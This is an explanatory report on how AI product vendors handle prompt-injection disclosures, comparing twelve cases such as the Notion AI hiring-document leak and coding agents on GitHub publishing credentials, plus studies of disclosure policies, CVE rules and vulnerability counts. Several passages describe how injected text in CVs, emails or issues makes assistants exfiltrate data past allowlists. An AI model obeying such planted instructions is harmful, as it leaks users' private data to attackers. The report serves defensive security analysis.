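Notion is an app for shared notes and documents, with an assistant that can edit them. On 24 December 2025 PromptArmor, a company that monitors the AI products its clients buy, reported that a CV with hidden text could make the assistant leak a hiring document, including salary expectations and comments on candidates. Notion asked the user to approve the assistant's edit, but it saved the edit, and the user's browser sent the data, before the user could answer.

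The report went through HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties for other companies, and was closed as "Not Applicable" on 29 December. PromptArmor published its findings on 7 January 2026. Notion contacted PromptArmor the same day and had a fix in place that night. PromptArmor's *Notion AI* later explained that HackerOne's staff had rejected the report before anyone at Notion saw it.

Low Orbit Security's *Radar #17* (2026) treats the case as proof that public disclosure works. Publication almost certainly caused this fix, because the report had been closed and Notion acted within hours of publication. But Notion hadn't refused to fix the flaw, so a phone call to the right person might have achieved the same result without alerting attackers, although a researcher whose report has been rejected may have no way to find that person. Notion confirmed a fix for document edits, but PromptArmor's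 timeline doesn't mention one for the similar leak it had described in Notion's email drafts.

Companies can set AI agents on GitHub, a site where programmers store and discuss code, to start automatically when someone proposes a change or reports a problem. The agents read text from strangers while holding credentials, the secret keys that give them access to other systems. The engineer Aonan Guan, later working with researchers at Johns Hopkins University, got three such agents, from Anthropic, Google and GitHub, to publish those keys on GitHub itself.

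ThreatCluster's *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (2026), which reproduces Guan's account, reports how each company responded. Anthropic rated the flaw 9.4 out of 10 and paid $100. It said the agent wasn't designed to withstand prompt injection, added a warning to the instructions for users, and blocked the one command Guan had used to find the keys. Guan pointed out that another common command would reveal the same information. Google paid $1,337.

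GitHub closed the report as a known issue that it could not reproduce. After Guan showed that the product contained code meant to prevent this kind of theft, GitHub reopened the case and paid $500. It called the problem an architectural limitation and said it was exploring ways to restrict the agent further. BestHub's *Prompt Injection Threat* says that GitHub deployed a fix on 4 March 2026, but Guan's account doesn't mention one.

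None of the three companies had issued a CVE or a public advisory by late April, according to VentureBeat's *Three AI coding agents leaked secrets through a single prompt injection*. Customers would therefore have learned that their keys might have leaked only from Guan's article or the press coverage. Many were probably safe, because GitHub withholds keys by default when a change comes from an outsider's copy of the code. The automatic attacks mainly threatened projects that had turned this protection off.

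### Whether other vendors learn from a published attack

Gruss told Goldman that Aim had held back its findings until Microsoft finished the repair, hoping that publication would then alert other vendors. There is little sign that it did. EchoLeak sent data out through an image and an approved site, and Noma found the same combination at Salesforce less than seven weeks after EchoLeak became public. Notion was still loading images from unapproved sites six months after EchoLeak. Willison's *The Hidden Risk in Notion 3.0 AI Agents* describes an earlier demonstration against Notion, in September 2025, in which Abi Raghuram used hidden text in a PDF to make its new agent leak data through web search.

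The assistant in Superhuman, an email app, could also leak dozens of emails, because the app accepted images from a Google address that also hosts Google's online forms, and anyone can set up a form to collect data. In *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails*, Willison credits the company with treating the report as urgent and fixing the problem. Four separate disclosures between 7 and 15 January 2026, all involving stolen data, covered Notion, Superhuman, IBM's Bob and Anthropic's Claude Cowork, according to Breached.Company.

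A list of approved sites protects a product only if attackers can't exploit any site on it. EchoLeak used a Microsoft service that fetched other addresses, the Salesforce attack used a domain whose registration had expired, and the Superhuman attack used a public form. The GitHub agent could connect only to approved sites, but GitHub was one of them, and anybody can read a public project there. Engineers at each company may well have known about EchoLeak and believed that their own list protected them.

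These cases can't show how many other vendors read about EchoLeak and quietly checked their products, because those products would have had no leak for a researcher to find.

### Twelve responses compared

The table covers the 12 cases with enough published dates to follow the order of events. It separates fixes that closed one attack route, such as blocking a command, from restrictions on what the product may do.

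| Product and case | Reported | Fixed | Published | Type of response | Later attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 Copilot, EchoLeak | January 2025 | May 2025 | 11 June 2025 | Route closed; optional restriction reported | New attack: SearchLeak |
| Copilot Studio, Zenity's attack | 21 February 2025 | Within two months | By July 2025 | Route closed | New attack: ShareLeak |
| ChatGPT, ShadowLeak | 18 June 2025 | Early August 2025 | September 2025 | Restriction on opening links | Bypass: ZombieAgent |
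| Salesforce Agentforce, ForcedLeak | 28 July 2025 | By 8 September 2025 | 25 September 2025 | Restriction on producing links | Bypass: PipeLeak |
| Copilot Personal, Reprompt | 31 August 2025 | January 2026 | January 2026 | Unclear | New attack, August 2026 |
| ChatGPT, ZombieAgent | September 2025 | Mid-December 2025 | 8 January 2026 | Restriction on links from emails | None found |
| Anthropic's agent on GitHub | 17 October 2025 | 25 November 2025 | 15 April 2026 | Route closed | Bypass described by the finder |
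| Google's agent on GitHub | 29 October 2025 | Unclear | 15 April 2026 | Unclear | None found |
| Copilot Studio, ShareLeak | 24 November 2025 | 15 January 2026 | 15 April 2026 | Unclear | None confirmed |
| Notion AI | 24 December 2025 | 7 January 2026 | 7 January 2026 | Route closed | None found |
| GitHub's Copilot agent | 8 February 2026 | 4 March 2026, disputed | 15 April 2026 | Unclear | None found |
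| Salesforce Agentforce, PipeLeak | Unknown | By April 2026 | 15 April 2026 | Approval required for email actions | None found |

Vendors closed a route in three cases, restricted the product in four, and apparently did both after EchoLeak. The published accounts of the other four cases don't make clear what changed. Two of the restrictions, OpenAI's first rule and Salesforce's rule about links, were so narrow that each worked much like a closed route. If they are counted that way, the totals become five closed routes and two restrictions.

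Researchers got past both of those narrow rules. No bypass of the two broader ones has turned up, but researchers have had less time to work on them. OpenAI's rule about links from emails dates from December 2025, and Salesforce's approval step dates from about April 2026.

Vendors usually acted fairly quickly. Of the nine cases with reasonably clear dates for both the report and the fix, six were fixed in less than two months. EchoLeak and Reprompt, both in Microsoft's products, took about four months or more. The fix came before publication in at least seven of the 12 cases, and clearly came afterwards only in the Notion case. If public demonstrations drive defence, they seem to do so mainly through the private reports that precede them.

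Researchers soon got past the fixes. All five of the flaws reported before September 2025 were followed by another published flaw in the same product. This probably exaggerates how often fixes fail, because reports of new attacks tend to mention old ones, which makes flaws with successors easier to find. Still, the five include flaws in products from Microsoft, OpenAI and Salesforce, which have large security teams and strong reasons to avoid a second embarrassment.

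### Why the published cases are a biased sample

Security companies found nine of the 12 flaws, and most of these companies sell protection against the kind of attack they describe. Ravia's account of EchoLeak ends by recommending Aim's own product. Capsule published ShareLeak and PipeLeak on the day it launched publicly and announced $7 million in funding. Radware (2026), which also sells security products, warned that ZombieAgent could feed a growing, worm-like campaign inside organisations, although its evidence was a demonstration by its own researchers.

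The flaws are real, since the vendors paid for them, fixed them or issued CVEs, but the finders' interest influences which flaws become public and how alarming they sound. A silent leak of a whole mailbox is a better advertisement than an injection that slightly distorts a summary, so published cases are mostly about stolen data. Researchers also concentrate on famous products. Microsoft appears four times in the table, or five counting GitHub, which it owns, but this may reflect how many people study its products more than how secure they are.

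Vendors might have made some of these changes without any report. GitHub said it already knew about the limitation that Guan exploited. OpenAI was running its own automated attacker during the months Radware's second report was open, and could have found the same gap. The evidence that a report led to a fix is strongest where the fix closely matches the attack, as with the single command that Anthropic blocked and OpenAI's rule against adding to addresses. It is much weaker for the broad improvements that would matter most, because vendors work on those for many reasons.

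Much also stays private. Microsoft says it looks for variants of every flaw outsiders report, but it doesn't publish what it finds. Ravia mentions further vulnerabilities that Aim discovered while working on EchoLeak, and Capsule found flaws in coding agents that it declined to name. Failed attempts leave even less of a record, because a researcher who can't get past a vendor's fix has nothing to announce. Published cases therefore almost never show that a fix held.

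## What vendors' disclosure policies say and leave out

Many vendors publish a disclosure policy, a web page that sets out which products and flaws they accept reports on, what testing they allow and whether they pay. A researcher who works on an attack the vendor has ruled out may get no money or credit, and the vendor may not fix the flaw.

*Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined how 264 AI vendors handle vulnerability reports. More than a third had no way to receive them, and fewer than a fifth mentioned AI flaws in their policies.

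### How the study worked

Piao and colleagues, who presented the study at USENIX Security in 2026, took vendors from product lists that the research firm Gartner publishes for software buyers. They left out companies that merely put a chatbot on their website. They searched each vendor's site, bug bounty platforms and search engines for a disclosure policy, and found 168 documents, ranging from detailed rules to just an email address.

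For the 48 vendors that mentioned AI flaws, the researchers compared current policies with older versions, mostly from the Internet Archive, and found 205 AI-related changes between 2018 and 2025. They then compared the policies with 320 incidents and 260 academic papers on AI security. The incidents came from the AI Incident Database, a public collection that relies heavily on news reports and covers discrimination and misinformation as well as attacks.

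Of the vendors, 40% ran a bug bounty, 16% accepted reports without paying for them, and 8% gave only a contact address. The remaining 36% had no reporting channel. That figure may be slightly too high because the researchers could have missed some channels, but someone trying to report a flaw would probably have missed them too.

### Most vendors don't mention AI

Piao and colleagues sorted the vendors into three groups, each with subgroups.

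| Group | Vendors | Approach to AI flaws | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proactive | 9 | Explain which AI flaws they want, often with examples or test guides | Google, Microsoft, Anthropic |
| | 29 | List AI products or flaws in an ordinary policy, with little explanation | Amazon, Apple, Nvidia |
| | 8 | Send AI issues to a separate channel that pays nothing | OpenAI, GitHub |
| Silent | 115 | Don't mention AI, either in a policy of their own (66) or in one on a bug bounty platform (49) | Cursor, Samsung, Zoom |
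| Restrictive | 96 | Have no channel for reports | Otter |
| | 7 | Refuse reports about AI | Tripadvisor, Nubank |

These labels can go out of date. OpenAI is listed among the vendors that pay nothing, but in 2025 it described a bounty for prompt injections that could expose a user's data. Nubank called its exclusion temporary.

A vendor whose policy doesn't mention AI may still accept a report of an AI flaw. Cursor's policy didn't mention AI, but the company had fixed a prompt injection that let an attacker run code through its agent. Platforms such as HackerOne and Bugcrowd also let researchers label reports to such vendors as AI flaws. Researchers still can't tell in advance whether the vendor will treat a report as valid.

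Companies that make models were the most open: 48% mentioned AI flaws, and only 8% had no reporting channel. Many other vendors build their products on these companies' models, which makes it harder to know where to send a report. If a small company's assistant follows instructions in a hostile email, the cause might be the model, the software around it, or both. Piao and colleagues recommend that the company either forward such reports or say publicly whose model it uses.

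### What vendors will accept

The table shows how often vendors explicitly accepted or excluded some of the main kinds of AI flaws. The counts are small because few policies name particular flaws.

| Flaw | Accepted | Excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Access to data that should be off limits | 9 | 0 |
| Missing or faulty authorisation | 8 | 0 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Model extraction (copying a model by studying its answers) | 9 | 1 |
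| Jailbreak | 3 | 8 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Hallucination (false statements by the model) | 1 | 6 |

The 71% acceptance rate for prompt injection means 10 mentions out of 14, in a study of 264 vendors. Some percentages in the paper's text disagree with its table. For hallucination, the text gives both 17% and 14%, while the table implies 14%. For harmful output, the text gives both 45% and 42%, while the table implies 45%. These differences are too small to affect the general pattern.

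Vendors readily accept reports of flaws that they can describe by the harm done, such as one customer reading another's data, whether the attacker used a database command or a hostile email. They also welcome reports of model extraction, which threatens their intellectual property. They are much less receptive to reports of jailbreaks. Google argues that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and may be impossible to prevent completely, but Anthropic has expanded its bounty to cover ways around its models' safeguards.

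Only 33 bounty programmes published their rewards for AI flaws. Twenty paid the same as for ordinary flaws of equal severity, nine generally paid more and four paid less. None offered more for an AI flaw than for the worst ordinary flaw, so the highest rewards give a researcher who can find both kinds no financial reason to prefer AI flaws.

### Testing the excuses on an attack that works 8% of the time

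Vendors gave five main reasons for excluding AI flaws: the flaw has no demonstrated impact (eight vendors), is expected behaviour (seven), cannot be reliably reproduced (five), poses a low risk (four) or cannot be patched (two). These reasons make sense for some reports, but less sense for an unreliable attack with serious consequences.

Suppose a stranger's email makes an assistant forward the user's tax documents in 8% of attempts. That rate is close to the 8.5% success rate of attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro in Gray Swan's contest.

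Skyscanner, a travel search company, described some issues as "acceptable behavior from LLM models". That description might fit a strange hotel recommendation, but it doesn't fit an assistant sending tax documents to a stranger, which no user expects.

Asana, which makes project management software, excluded bugs with no measurable security impact. This is the most reasonable of the five exclusions. The tax attack would meet the requirement if the finder could show the documents arriving in an outside account, but an injection that only distorted a summary might not. The requirement also encourages researchers to demonstrate a complete theft before they report anything, which may be another reason published cases mostly involve stolen data.

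Meta excluded problems that people can't consistently reproduce. If each attempt is independent, an employee who tries the tax attack three times has a 78% chance of failing every time, because 0.92³ ≈ 0.78. After ten attempts, the chance of no success is still 43%. The employee would need 36 attempts for a 95% chance of at least one success.

The success rate can still be reproduced. In 200 attempts, the attack should succeed about 16 times, and usually between 9 and 24 times. A vendor could therefore ask the finder how many attempts they made and how many worked, then run a similar test. That takes more work than checking an ordinary bug once, but it avoids rejecting a real leak because of bad luck.

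OpenAI said that model security issues don't suit a bounty because it can't fix them directly. That is a fair description of the model, which will probably remain vulnerable to some hostile text. But OpenAI can still fix the product, for example by preventing the assistant from sending files without approval. After ShadowLeak, it restricted how ChatGPT opened links, which didn't require fixing the model first.

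Confirming that retraining has worked is harder. If 36 attempts all fail after the vendor retrains the model, the success rate has probably fallen below 8%. But even if the new rate were 2%, all 36 would fail 48% of the time, so the vendor can say that the attack works less often but not that it has stopped working.

GitHub accepted some low risks to make its product more usable. Whether an 8% success rate is low depends on what happens in a successful attack and how many people the attacker can reach. If an attacker emails 10,000 people who use the assistant, about 800 of them will lose their documents. The same rate would matter much less if the victim had to paste in the hostile text and the worst outcome was a silly answer.

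### Did demonstrations change the policies?

The first AI-related policy change in the study came in December 2018, when Tripadvisor excluded its AI systems from its bounty. Such changes remained rare until 2023, when seven companies made one. At least 20 companies made one in 2024, and more than 15 did in the first eight months of 2025.

Research and incidents came much earlier than the policy changes. In 2006, academics were already asking whether machine learning could be secure, and the incident collection includes cases from the early 2010s involving these vendors. Researchers published the first model extraction attack in 2016, but no vendor in the study accepted reports of such attacks until Google and Microsoft did in 2023. The policy changes were also more concentrated in time, with 70% of the AI mentions in policies dating from 2023 and 2024, compared with about 45% of the incidents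 and papers.

The delay for prompt injection is less certain. Piao and colleagues report that Asana added a note on it in 2020, before ChatGPT existed. They date the note to March in one place and June in another, and the term "prompt injection" came into use only in 2022, so the note may be more recent than they report. If it is, vendors reacted more slowly to prompt injection than the study suggests.

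We would expect this order of events if demonstrations persuaded vendors to change their policies, but other explanations also fit. ChatGPT's release in late 2022 led many companies to launch AI products, attracted researchers and produced more incidents. Vendors have little reason to include AI products in their bounty programmes before they have any, so the launches alone could explain most of the rush in 2023 and 2024.

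The seven-year gap for model extraction also suggests that publishing an attack isn't enough to make vendors care about it. They may have needed a commercial product worth copying first.

The incidents and the policies also often cover different subjects. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41% of the incidents, but only 5% of vendors accepted reports about such problems. If bad publicity from incidents had driven the policies, more vendors would presumably have included these problems. Technical research matches the policies better, since both concentrate on attacks such as model extraction, but that may just be because vendors and academics share an idea of what counts as security.

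The study includes no interviews with the people who wrote the policies. The evidence that attack research changed these policies would be stronger if a vendor had explained that a particular demonstration led to a change, or if several vendors had added the same flaw to their policies within weeks of its publication. The study also had no access to private bounties or internal decisions, so some vendors may have accepted reports of AI flaws years before they said so publicly.

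### Legal protection and the duty to report

Testing a hosted AI product means attacking someone else's computers, and doing so without permission risks legal trouble. Some vendors therefore offer a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow the policy. Piao and colleagues found safe harbours in 67% of the policies that mentioned AI and 18% of the others. By those figures, about one in five of the 264 vendors offered this protection.

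Companies with detailed policies tend both to mention AI and to promise researchers legal protection, so mentioning AI probably isn't what leads them to make the promise. The promise can't bind a prosecutor or the separate company that supplies the model. If it covers only permitted testing, a researcher who tries an excluded jailbreak may lose its protection. Researchers worried about this have a reason to test software on their own machines, or to keep quiet about what they find in hosted products.

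Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required makers of software and connected devices sold in the EU to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product, and also to inform affected users. A researcher's demonstration doesn't trigger this duty, but the duty gives the vendor a stronger reason to fix the flaw before a criminal uses it. The Act could also discourage vendors from searching thoroughly for signs of exploitation, because the deadline starts when they become aware of it.

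From December 2027, the Act will also require these companies to have a disclosure policy, which should reduce the number with no reporting channel. But the Act mostly doesn't apply to services that run entirely on the vendor's servers, as many AI products do.

### When an AI flaw gets a CVE

A vendor can accept a report, pay for it and fix the flaw without anything appearing in the public CVE catalogue. Many large vendors assign CVEs for their own products, under rules that the CVE Program last revised in August 2026. The rules have no separate test for AI, but several are relevant to it.

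Under the CVE rules, a flaw must have a security impact, and getting past an "inherently imperfect" detection method shouldn't normally count. Rewording an email to fool a filter therefore probably wouldn't earn a CVE, although the leak that followed might. The rules make an exception for methods that are fundamentally ineffective. Somebody could argue that the exception covers the defences that adaptive attacks beat more than 90% of the time, but the rules leave this to judgement.

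A flaw can get a CVE even if no fix exists, so OpenAI's reason for excluding model issues from its bug bounty would not justify excluding them from the CVE catalogue.

The rules are less clear about a weakness that many products share. If the underlying technology can be used safely, each product that uses it unsafely gets its own CVE; otherwise, one CVE covers them all. Designs like CaMeL suggest that language models can be used safely for at least some tasks, which favours separate CVEs. The rule for uncertain cases also favours separate CVEs.

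The catalogue includes a prompt injection flaw in GitLab, a platform for storing and developing code. A researcher reported it through GitLab's bug bounty programme on HackerOne, according to CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer security response centre. The entry lists the affected versions, which is useful to the many companies that run GitLab on their own servers.

The CVE Program's AI working group asked its members which flaws deserved a CVE and got "surprisingly mixed results" (CVE Program, 2025). By October 2025, the group had drafted a guide for companies that release AI products and told the CVE Board that most problems arise in applications rather than in models (CVE Board, 2025).

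NVIDIA, which makes AI chips and software, also wants CVEs to cover applications and not models. It regards a model's tendency to memorise data or be manipulated by hostile input as a statistical property that application developers should allow for. Companies that release models, including NVIDIA, would then avoid many CVEs, though NVIDIA would still be responsible for flaws in its other software. The security company Zafran points out in *No CVE No Problem* that the cause of a flaw can be hard to locate, because it might be in the model, the documents it retrieves, the code that calls its tools or the customer's configuration.

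The CVE Program (2026) held a forum on AI in July 2026, and more than 700 people registered. It was mostly about AI tools that find flaws in all kinds of software, and it didn't settle which flaws in AI products qualify for a CVE. Participants said that they were spending more time deciding whether reports deserved a CVE, and that some CVEs were coming out late. Borderline AI cases now go to people who already have too many reports to review.

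Vendors' own decisions will therefore matter a great deal. Callahan, in *Anthropic’s CNA Designation Marks the Industrialization of Vulnerability Discovery*, reports that on 28 July 2026 Anthropic gained the power to assign CVEs for its own software and services. It is now the first to decide whether flaws like the one in its GitHub agent get a CVE.

### How a hosted fix can disappear from view

Suppose a researcher privately reports that a hosted assistant leaks email, and the vendor fixes its servers that night. Under the CVE Program's rules, the vendor should publish the flaw and assign a CVE if it could cause significant harm or if customers need to do something about it. Customers have nothing to install in this case, so the decision depends mainly on how much harm the vendor thinks the flaw could cause.

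If the vendor decides not to publish the vulnerability and doesn't expect anyone else to, CVE rules forbid it to assign an identifier. If the researcher has also accepted a bounty on condition of silence, customers may never learn that their email was exposed, and other vendors can't check their products for the same mistake.

The researcher can prevent this by publishing. If the vendor then refuses to assign a CVE, or doesn't answer within 72 hours, another body in the CVE Program must decide whether the flaw qualifies. The August 2026 revision also requires vendors that assign CVEs to accept requests without imposing conditions that would block publication. A vendor that doesn't comply loses its right to decide first. This should help researchers who want a public record, but it doesn't affect flaws that both the researcher and the vendor are content to keep quiet.

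A CVE for a hosted product carries a tag marking the product as hosted, so customers can see that they probably don't need to install anything. Some people doubt that such entries are useful. In January 2025 the CVE Board planned to propose a conference panel on cloud flaws and "no-action CVEs". These entries mainly help customers look back, since a company that knows when its assistant was vulnerable can check whether anything leaked.

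### What a missing CVE means

OWASP, a community of software security specialists, publishes regular round-ups of AI incidents. Its edition for 1 January to 11 April (OWASP, 2026) reportedly included eight incidents, only one of which had a CVE. This does not mean that the CVE catalogue misses seven-eighths of AI flaws.

OWASP says the round-up isn't exhaustive, and some of the incidents didn't involve a flaw in an AI product. In one, attackers used Claude and ChatGPT to help them break into Mexican government agencies, exposing about 150 gigabytes of data, according to SC Media's *AI-driven attacks target governments, cloud agents, supply chains*. The chatbots were the attackers' tools, so there may have been no flaw in them to catalogue. An earlier edition, OWASP (2025), likewise listed a scam using faked voices alongside a flaw in NVIDIA's software that had a CVE.

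The 12 case reports compared earlier are a slightly better guide, because all of them involved flaws in products. At least two of the flaws, EchoLeak and ShareLeak, got CVEs. Both were in products from Microsoft, which had promised in 2024 to catalogue critical flaws in its cloud services. The flaw in Anthropic's GitHub agent still had no CVE in late April 2026, although Anthropic gave it a higher severity rating than ShareLeak's. In these cases, whether a flaw got a CVE seems to have depended more on the vendor's publishing habits than on the flaw's severity.

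## Counting vulnerabilities in AI products

Published counts of vulnerabilities in AI products all show a rise, but they differ in the size of the rise and in their totals. For 2024, three security companies reported 4, 439 and 1,583 vulnerabilities. All three used public vulnerability records and differed mainly in what they counted as an AI vulnerability.

### What each count includes

Girnus, Ciancaglini and colleagues at the security company Trend Micro used the broadest definition in *Fault Lines in the AI Ecosystem*. They searched the company's database of CVEs for AI keywords and had a language model check the matches. Their total covers everything from chatbots to graphics chip drivers. Maugeri (2025), in *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, also used language models to sort CVEs, but separated attacks on AI itself from conventional flaws in the software used to build AI products.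 Jordan (2025), in *State of AI Vulnerability 2025*, an article for the security company Fluency, looked for flaws in AI frameworks and the products that use them, and left out secondary tools.

Wallarm sells protection for APIs, the interfaces through which programs send each other requests. Its *Annual 2025 API ThreatStats Report* (2025) links nearly all the AI flaws it counts to APIs, while its *API ThreatStats Report 2026* (2026) uses revised definitions. The most recent figures come from *The number of vulnerabilities within AI services surged tenfold* (2026), by the security company Kaspersky. Kaspersky combines the CVE catalogue with a Russian database and GitHub's security advisories, according to its *Exploits and vulnerabilities in Q2 2026* (2026).

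| Source | Period | What it counts | Number | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Girnus and colleagues (Trend Micro) | 2025 | CVEs in AI software and hardware, including graphics drivers | 2,130, or 4.42% of all CVEs | Up 34.6% from 1,583 in 2024 |
| Maugeri | 2021 to 2025 | CVEs relevant to AI | 1.57% of about 128,000, or roughly 2,000 | No figure |
| | | Attacks on AI as such | 0.52%, or roughly 670 | More since 2024; no figure |
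| Jordan (Fluency) | Part of 2025 | CVEs in AI frameworks and products that use them | 13 | 4 in all of 2024 |
| Wallarm, 2025 edition | 2024 | CVEs in AI products | 439 | Up 1,025% from 39 in 2023 |
| Wallarm, 2026 edition | 2025 | AI flaws among 67,058 security bulletins | 2,185 | Up 398% from 439 in 2024 |
| Kaspersky | April to June 2026 | Flaws in language models, AI tools and plugins | 935 | Ten times the last quarter of 2025 |

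The 2025 totals of 2,130 and 2,185 are almost certainly close by coincidence, so they don't confirm each other. The same two companies' totals for 2024 were far apart, and Wallarm started from 39% more records than there were CVEs in 2025.

Wallarm's fivefold rise is also doubtful. Its count of AI flaws that didn't directly involve an API rose from about 99 in 2024 to 1,399 in 2025. Trend Micro's total for AI flaws of all kinds rose by only about a third that year, so a fourteenfold increase in one kind is hard to believe. Wallarm's new definitions evidently cover many flaws that the old ones missed, although Wallarm describes them as tighter.

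Jordan accuses Wallarm of calling almost any flaw near an API an AI vulnerability, for marketing reasons. Wallarm does have a commercial interest, but its 2024 list includes 35 flaws in PaddlePaddle, a framework for building AI models. Jordan's narrower definition also covers AI frameworks, yet Jordan found only four flaws in all of 2024, so Jordan's count must omit many that fit the definition. The count also mistakenly includes a flaw in ASUS AI Suite 3, a utility for adjusting a computer's motherboard.

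The tenfold rise in Kaspersky's count starts from a low base. Its figures imply about 94 flaws in the last quarter of 2025, when Trend Micro, using a broader definition, was counting an average of more than 500 a quarter. Critical flaws in Kaspersky's count rose only about fivefold, to 119, so their share of its total fell from roughly 25% to 13%.

Keyword searches also pick up the wrong records. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard way to connect language models to tools and data. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (He, Patel and Wang, 2026) searched for CVEs that mentioned MCP between January 2025 and February 2026. The search returned 119 records, or 108 after removing duplicates and invalid entries. Two-thirds of the 108 were about something else with the same initials, in fields such as chip packaging and industrial control, and only 24 passed all the checks.

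For 2025, Girnus et al. counted 95 flaws in MCP servers, and Wallarm counted 315 related to MCP. He et al. may have excluded some real flaws because they dropped incomplete records, but the larger counts probably contain mistakes too. Girnus et al. report 102 MCP flaws since 2018, 95 of them from 2025 and none from 2024. The other seven would have to be older than MCP, which came out in late 2024.

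### Graphics chips and agents

More than half of the flaws in Trend Micro's total for 2018 to 2025 (3,127 of 6,086) are in graphics processors, their drivers and other AI hardware. These are mostly memory-handling errors that let someone with limited access to a machine gain more. They matter to a company that rents out AI servers, but have little to do with an assistant that follows instructions in a hostile email. Many of the affected drivers also run on ordinary gaming computers.

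Including hardware flaws inflates the number of AI flaws but doesn't create the upward trend, which is steeper without them. Girnus and colleagues forecast hardware flaws for 2026, and their percentages imply about 750 in 2024 and 910 in 2025. Excluding these, AI flaws rose from about 835 to 1,220, or by 46%.

Flaw counts grew fastest in the newest products. Between 2024 and 2025, flaws rose from 74 to 263 in agents, from 419 to 756 in tools and applications built on language models, and from 0 to 95 in MCP servers. These figures can't be added because one flaw can belong to several categories. For example, a missing permission check in an MCP server might count under all three.

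The evidence that the flaws became more dangerous is weaker. The number with a critical CVSS score fell from 141 to 124, while the number with a high score rose from 343 to 517. Almost half of the AI entries since 2018 have no score, so scoring them could change either trend.

### What one audit did to the total

In 2021, the number of AI flaws in Trend Micro's data rose from 194 to 539. Girnus and colleagues attribute the increase to Google's security audit of TensorFlow, its widely used software for building machine learning models.

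An audit finds flaws that are already in the code, so TensorFlow's users were probably in more danger in 2020, before anyone had reported these flaws, than after installing the fixes. Anyone who relied on the total would instead have concluded that AI software had become almost three times as dangerous in a year.

The total didn't fall back afterwards. It was 569 in 2022 and 692 in 2023, and Girnus and colleagues say Google's audits drove the numbers throughout those years. They argue that the rise since 2024 is different because it extends across many kinds of product. That breadth rules out a single audit as the cause, but not a general increase in attention to AI.

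The figures for OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that people run themselves and connect to their messaging apps, call for similar caution. Kaspersky recorded more than 200 CVEs for it in the second quarter of 2026, which placed it twelfth among all software projects. If Kaspersky's total of 935 AI flaws includes them all, OpenClaw accounted for more than a fifth of the total. Without OpenClaw, the total would still be nearly eight times as high as at the end of 2025, so most of the rise came from other products.

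OpenClaw may well be unusually insecure. In one case, a crafted link could make it send an attacker its access token, which works like a password. But it is also popular, and anyone can read its code. A closed product with just as many flaws could have a much shorter list of reported vulnerabilities because fewer people can examine it.

Other counts also depend heavily on a few products. *The AI CVE exploitation evidence story*, by the security company Expel, covers more than 1,250 CVEs from 50 AI vendors, and about 770 of them are in ten products. The most, 161, are in n8n, a tool for automating office work. Expel lists 102 for OpenClaw, about half as many as Kaspersky recorded in a single quarter.

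### More products and new features

The simplest explanation for the rise is that there are more AI products, which can raise the total number of reported flaws even if each product gets safer. For example, Girnus and colleagues found 1,467 MCP servers exposed to the internet in late 2025, nearly three times as many as in their first search.

According to HackerOne (2025), the number of customer programmes that accept reports of AI flaws rose by 270% in a year, to 1,121, while valid reports of such flaws rose by 210%. Valid reports per programme therefore fell by about 16%. This rough comparison suggests that growth in the number of products could explain the whole increase in reports.

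A year later, the company's figures showed the opposite trend. HackerOne (2026) reports that valid AI reports rose by 222% over two years. Its chief executive, Kara Sprague, said in Help Net Security's *What human hackers still do better than AI, according to HackerOne's CEO* (2026) that the number of programmes covering AI had doubled over the same period. That would mean reports per programme rose by 61%.

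The two sets of figures are hard to reconcile. For the number of programmes to have nearly quadrupled in the first year but only doubled over two years, almost half of them must have disappeared in the second. More likely, HackerOne changed how it counts. Even consistent figures would be a crude measure, since a programme may cover anything from a single chatbot to dozens of agents.

New features are a second explanation, and the growth in agent and MCP flaws fits it well. An MCP server lets a model use powerful tools, such as a program that manages files. He and colleagues confirmed 24 flaws, 18 of which arose because software passed on outside input without checking it properly. Kaspersky observes that injection flaws, in which a program treats outside text as a command, mostly affected web applications until agents became popular.

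Features can also add minor flaws to the count. Open WebUI, a program for chatting with language models, has a CVE because users with read-only access to a channel could pin messages in it. This counts as one flaw, the same as the leak of OpenClaw's access token.

AI products may also have more flaws because AI writes more of their code. Girnus and colleagues estimate that at least 20% of open-source MCP projects contain AI-generated code, and they found clear signs of it in 42.6% of the flaws they classified. They conclude that coding assistants are introducing vulnerabilities. This is plausible, but their figures don't establish that AI writes worse code than people do. The two percentages can't be compared directly, because the first is a share of projects and the second is a share of flaws, and tools that detect AI-written code make mistakes.

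### More people searching

Valid reports of prompt injection on HackerOne rose by 540% in the 2025 edition, faster than any other AI threat. The number of programmes covering AI rose by 270%, so prompt injection reports per programme rose by about 73%. Either the products became easier to attack or people searched harder. HackerOne's announcement gives no starting number, so the rise could be from 10 reports to 64 or from 1,000 to 6,400.

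There is good evidence that people did search harder. HackerOne's programmes paid researchers $81 million in the 2025 edition, 13% more than the year before, and $89.1 million in the year to June 2026. These sums cover all kinds of flaws, but Sprague says AI has pushed researchers towards more complex bugs with higher rewards. Synack (2026), which tests its customers' security, reports that its AI testing assignments rose 120% in 2025.

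Synack's testing more than doubled while catalogued AI flaws rose by a third, but the two figures describe different software. Synack's testers examine individual customers' systems, and flaws in those rarely get a CVE. The figures therefore don't show that each test found less than before or that the products improved.

Contests also direct attention to particular products. Pwn2Own, run by Trend Micro's Zero Day Initiative, pays people who break into widely used software and devices. Its 2025 Berlin event was the first with a category for AI infrastructure, whose targets included Nvidia's Triton Inference Server, which runs AI models for other programs.

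Girnus and colleagues told companies to expect many more flaws in such software during 2026, because reports have surged each time Pwn2Own has added a type of product. This is unusually direct support for the idea that more attention leads to more reported flaws, and it comes from Trend Micro, which runs the contest and sells protection against such flaws. The flaws are real, and finding them in a contest gives vendors a chance to fix them, but a rise that follows a new prize category is weak evidence that the software got worse.

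Kaspersky attributes the record number of CVEs of all kinds in the second quarter of 2026 mainly to the spread of AI, both for writing software and for finding flaws in it.

### More flaws entering the catalogue

The CVE catalogue as a whole grew by 17.9% in 2025. At that rate, the number of AI flaws would have risen by 283 from 2024. It rose by 547, so the general trend accounts for about half of the increase.

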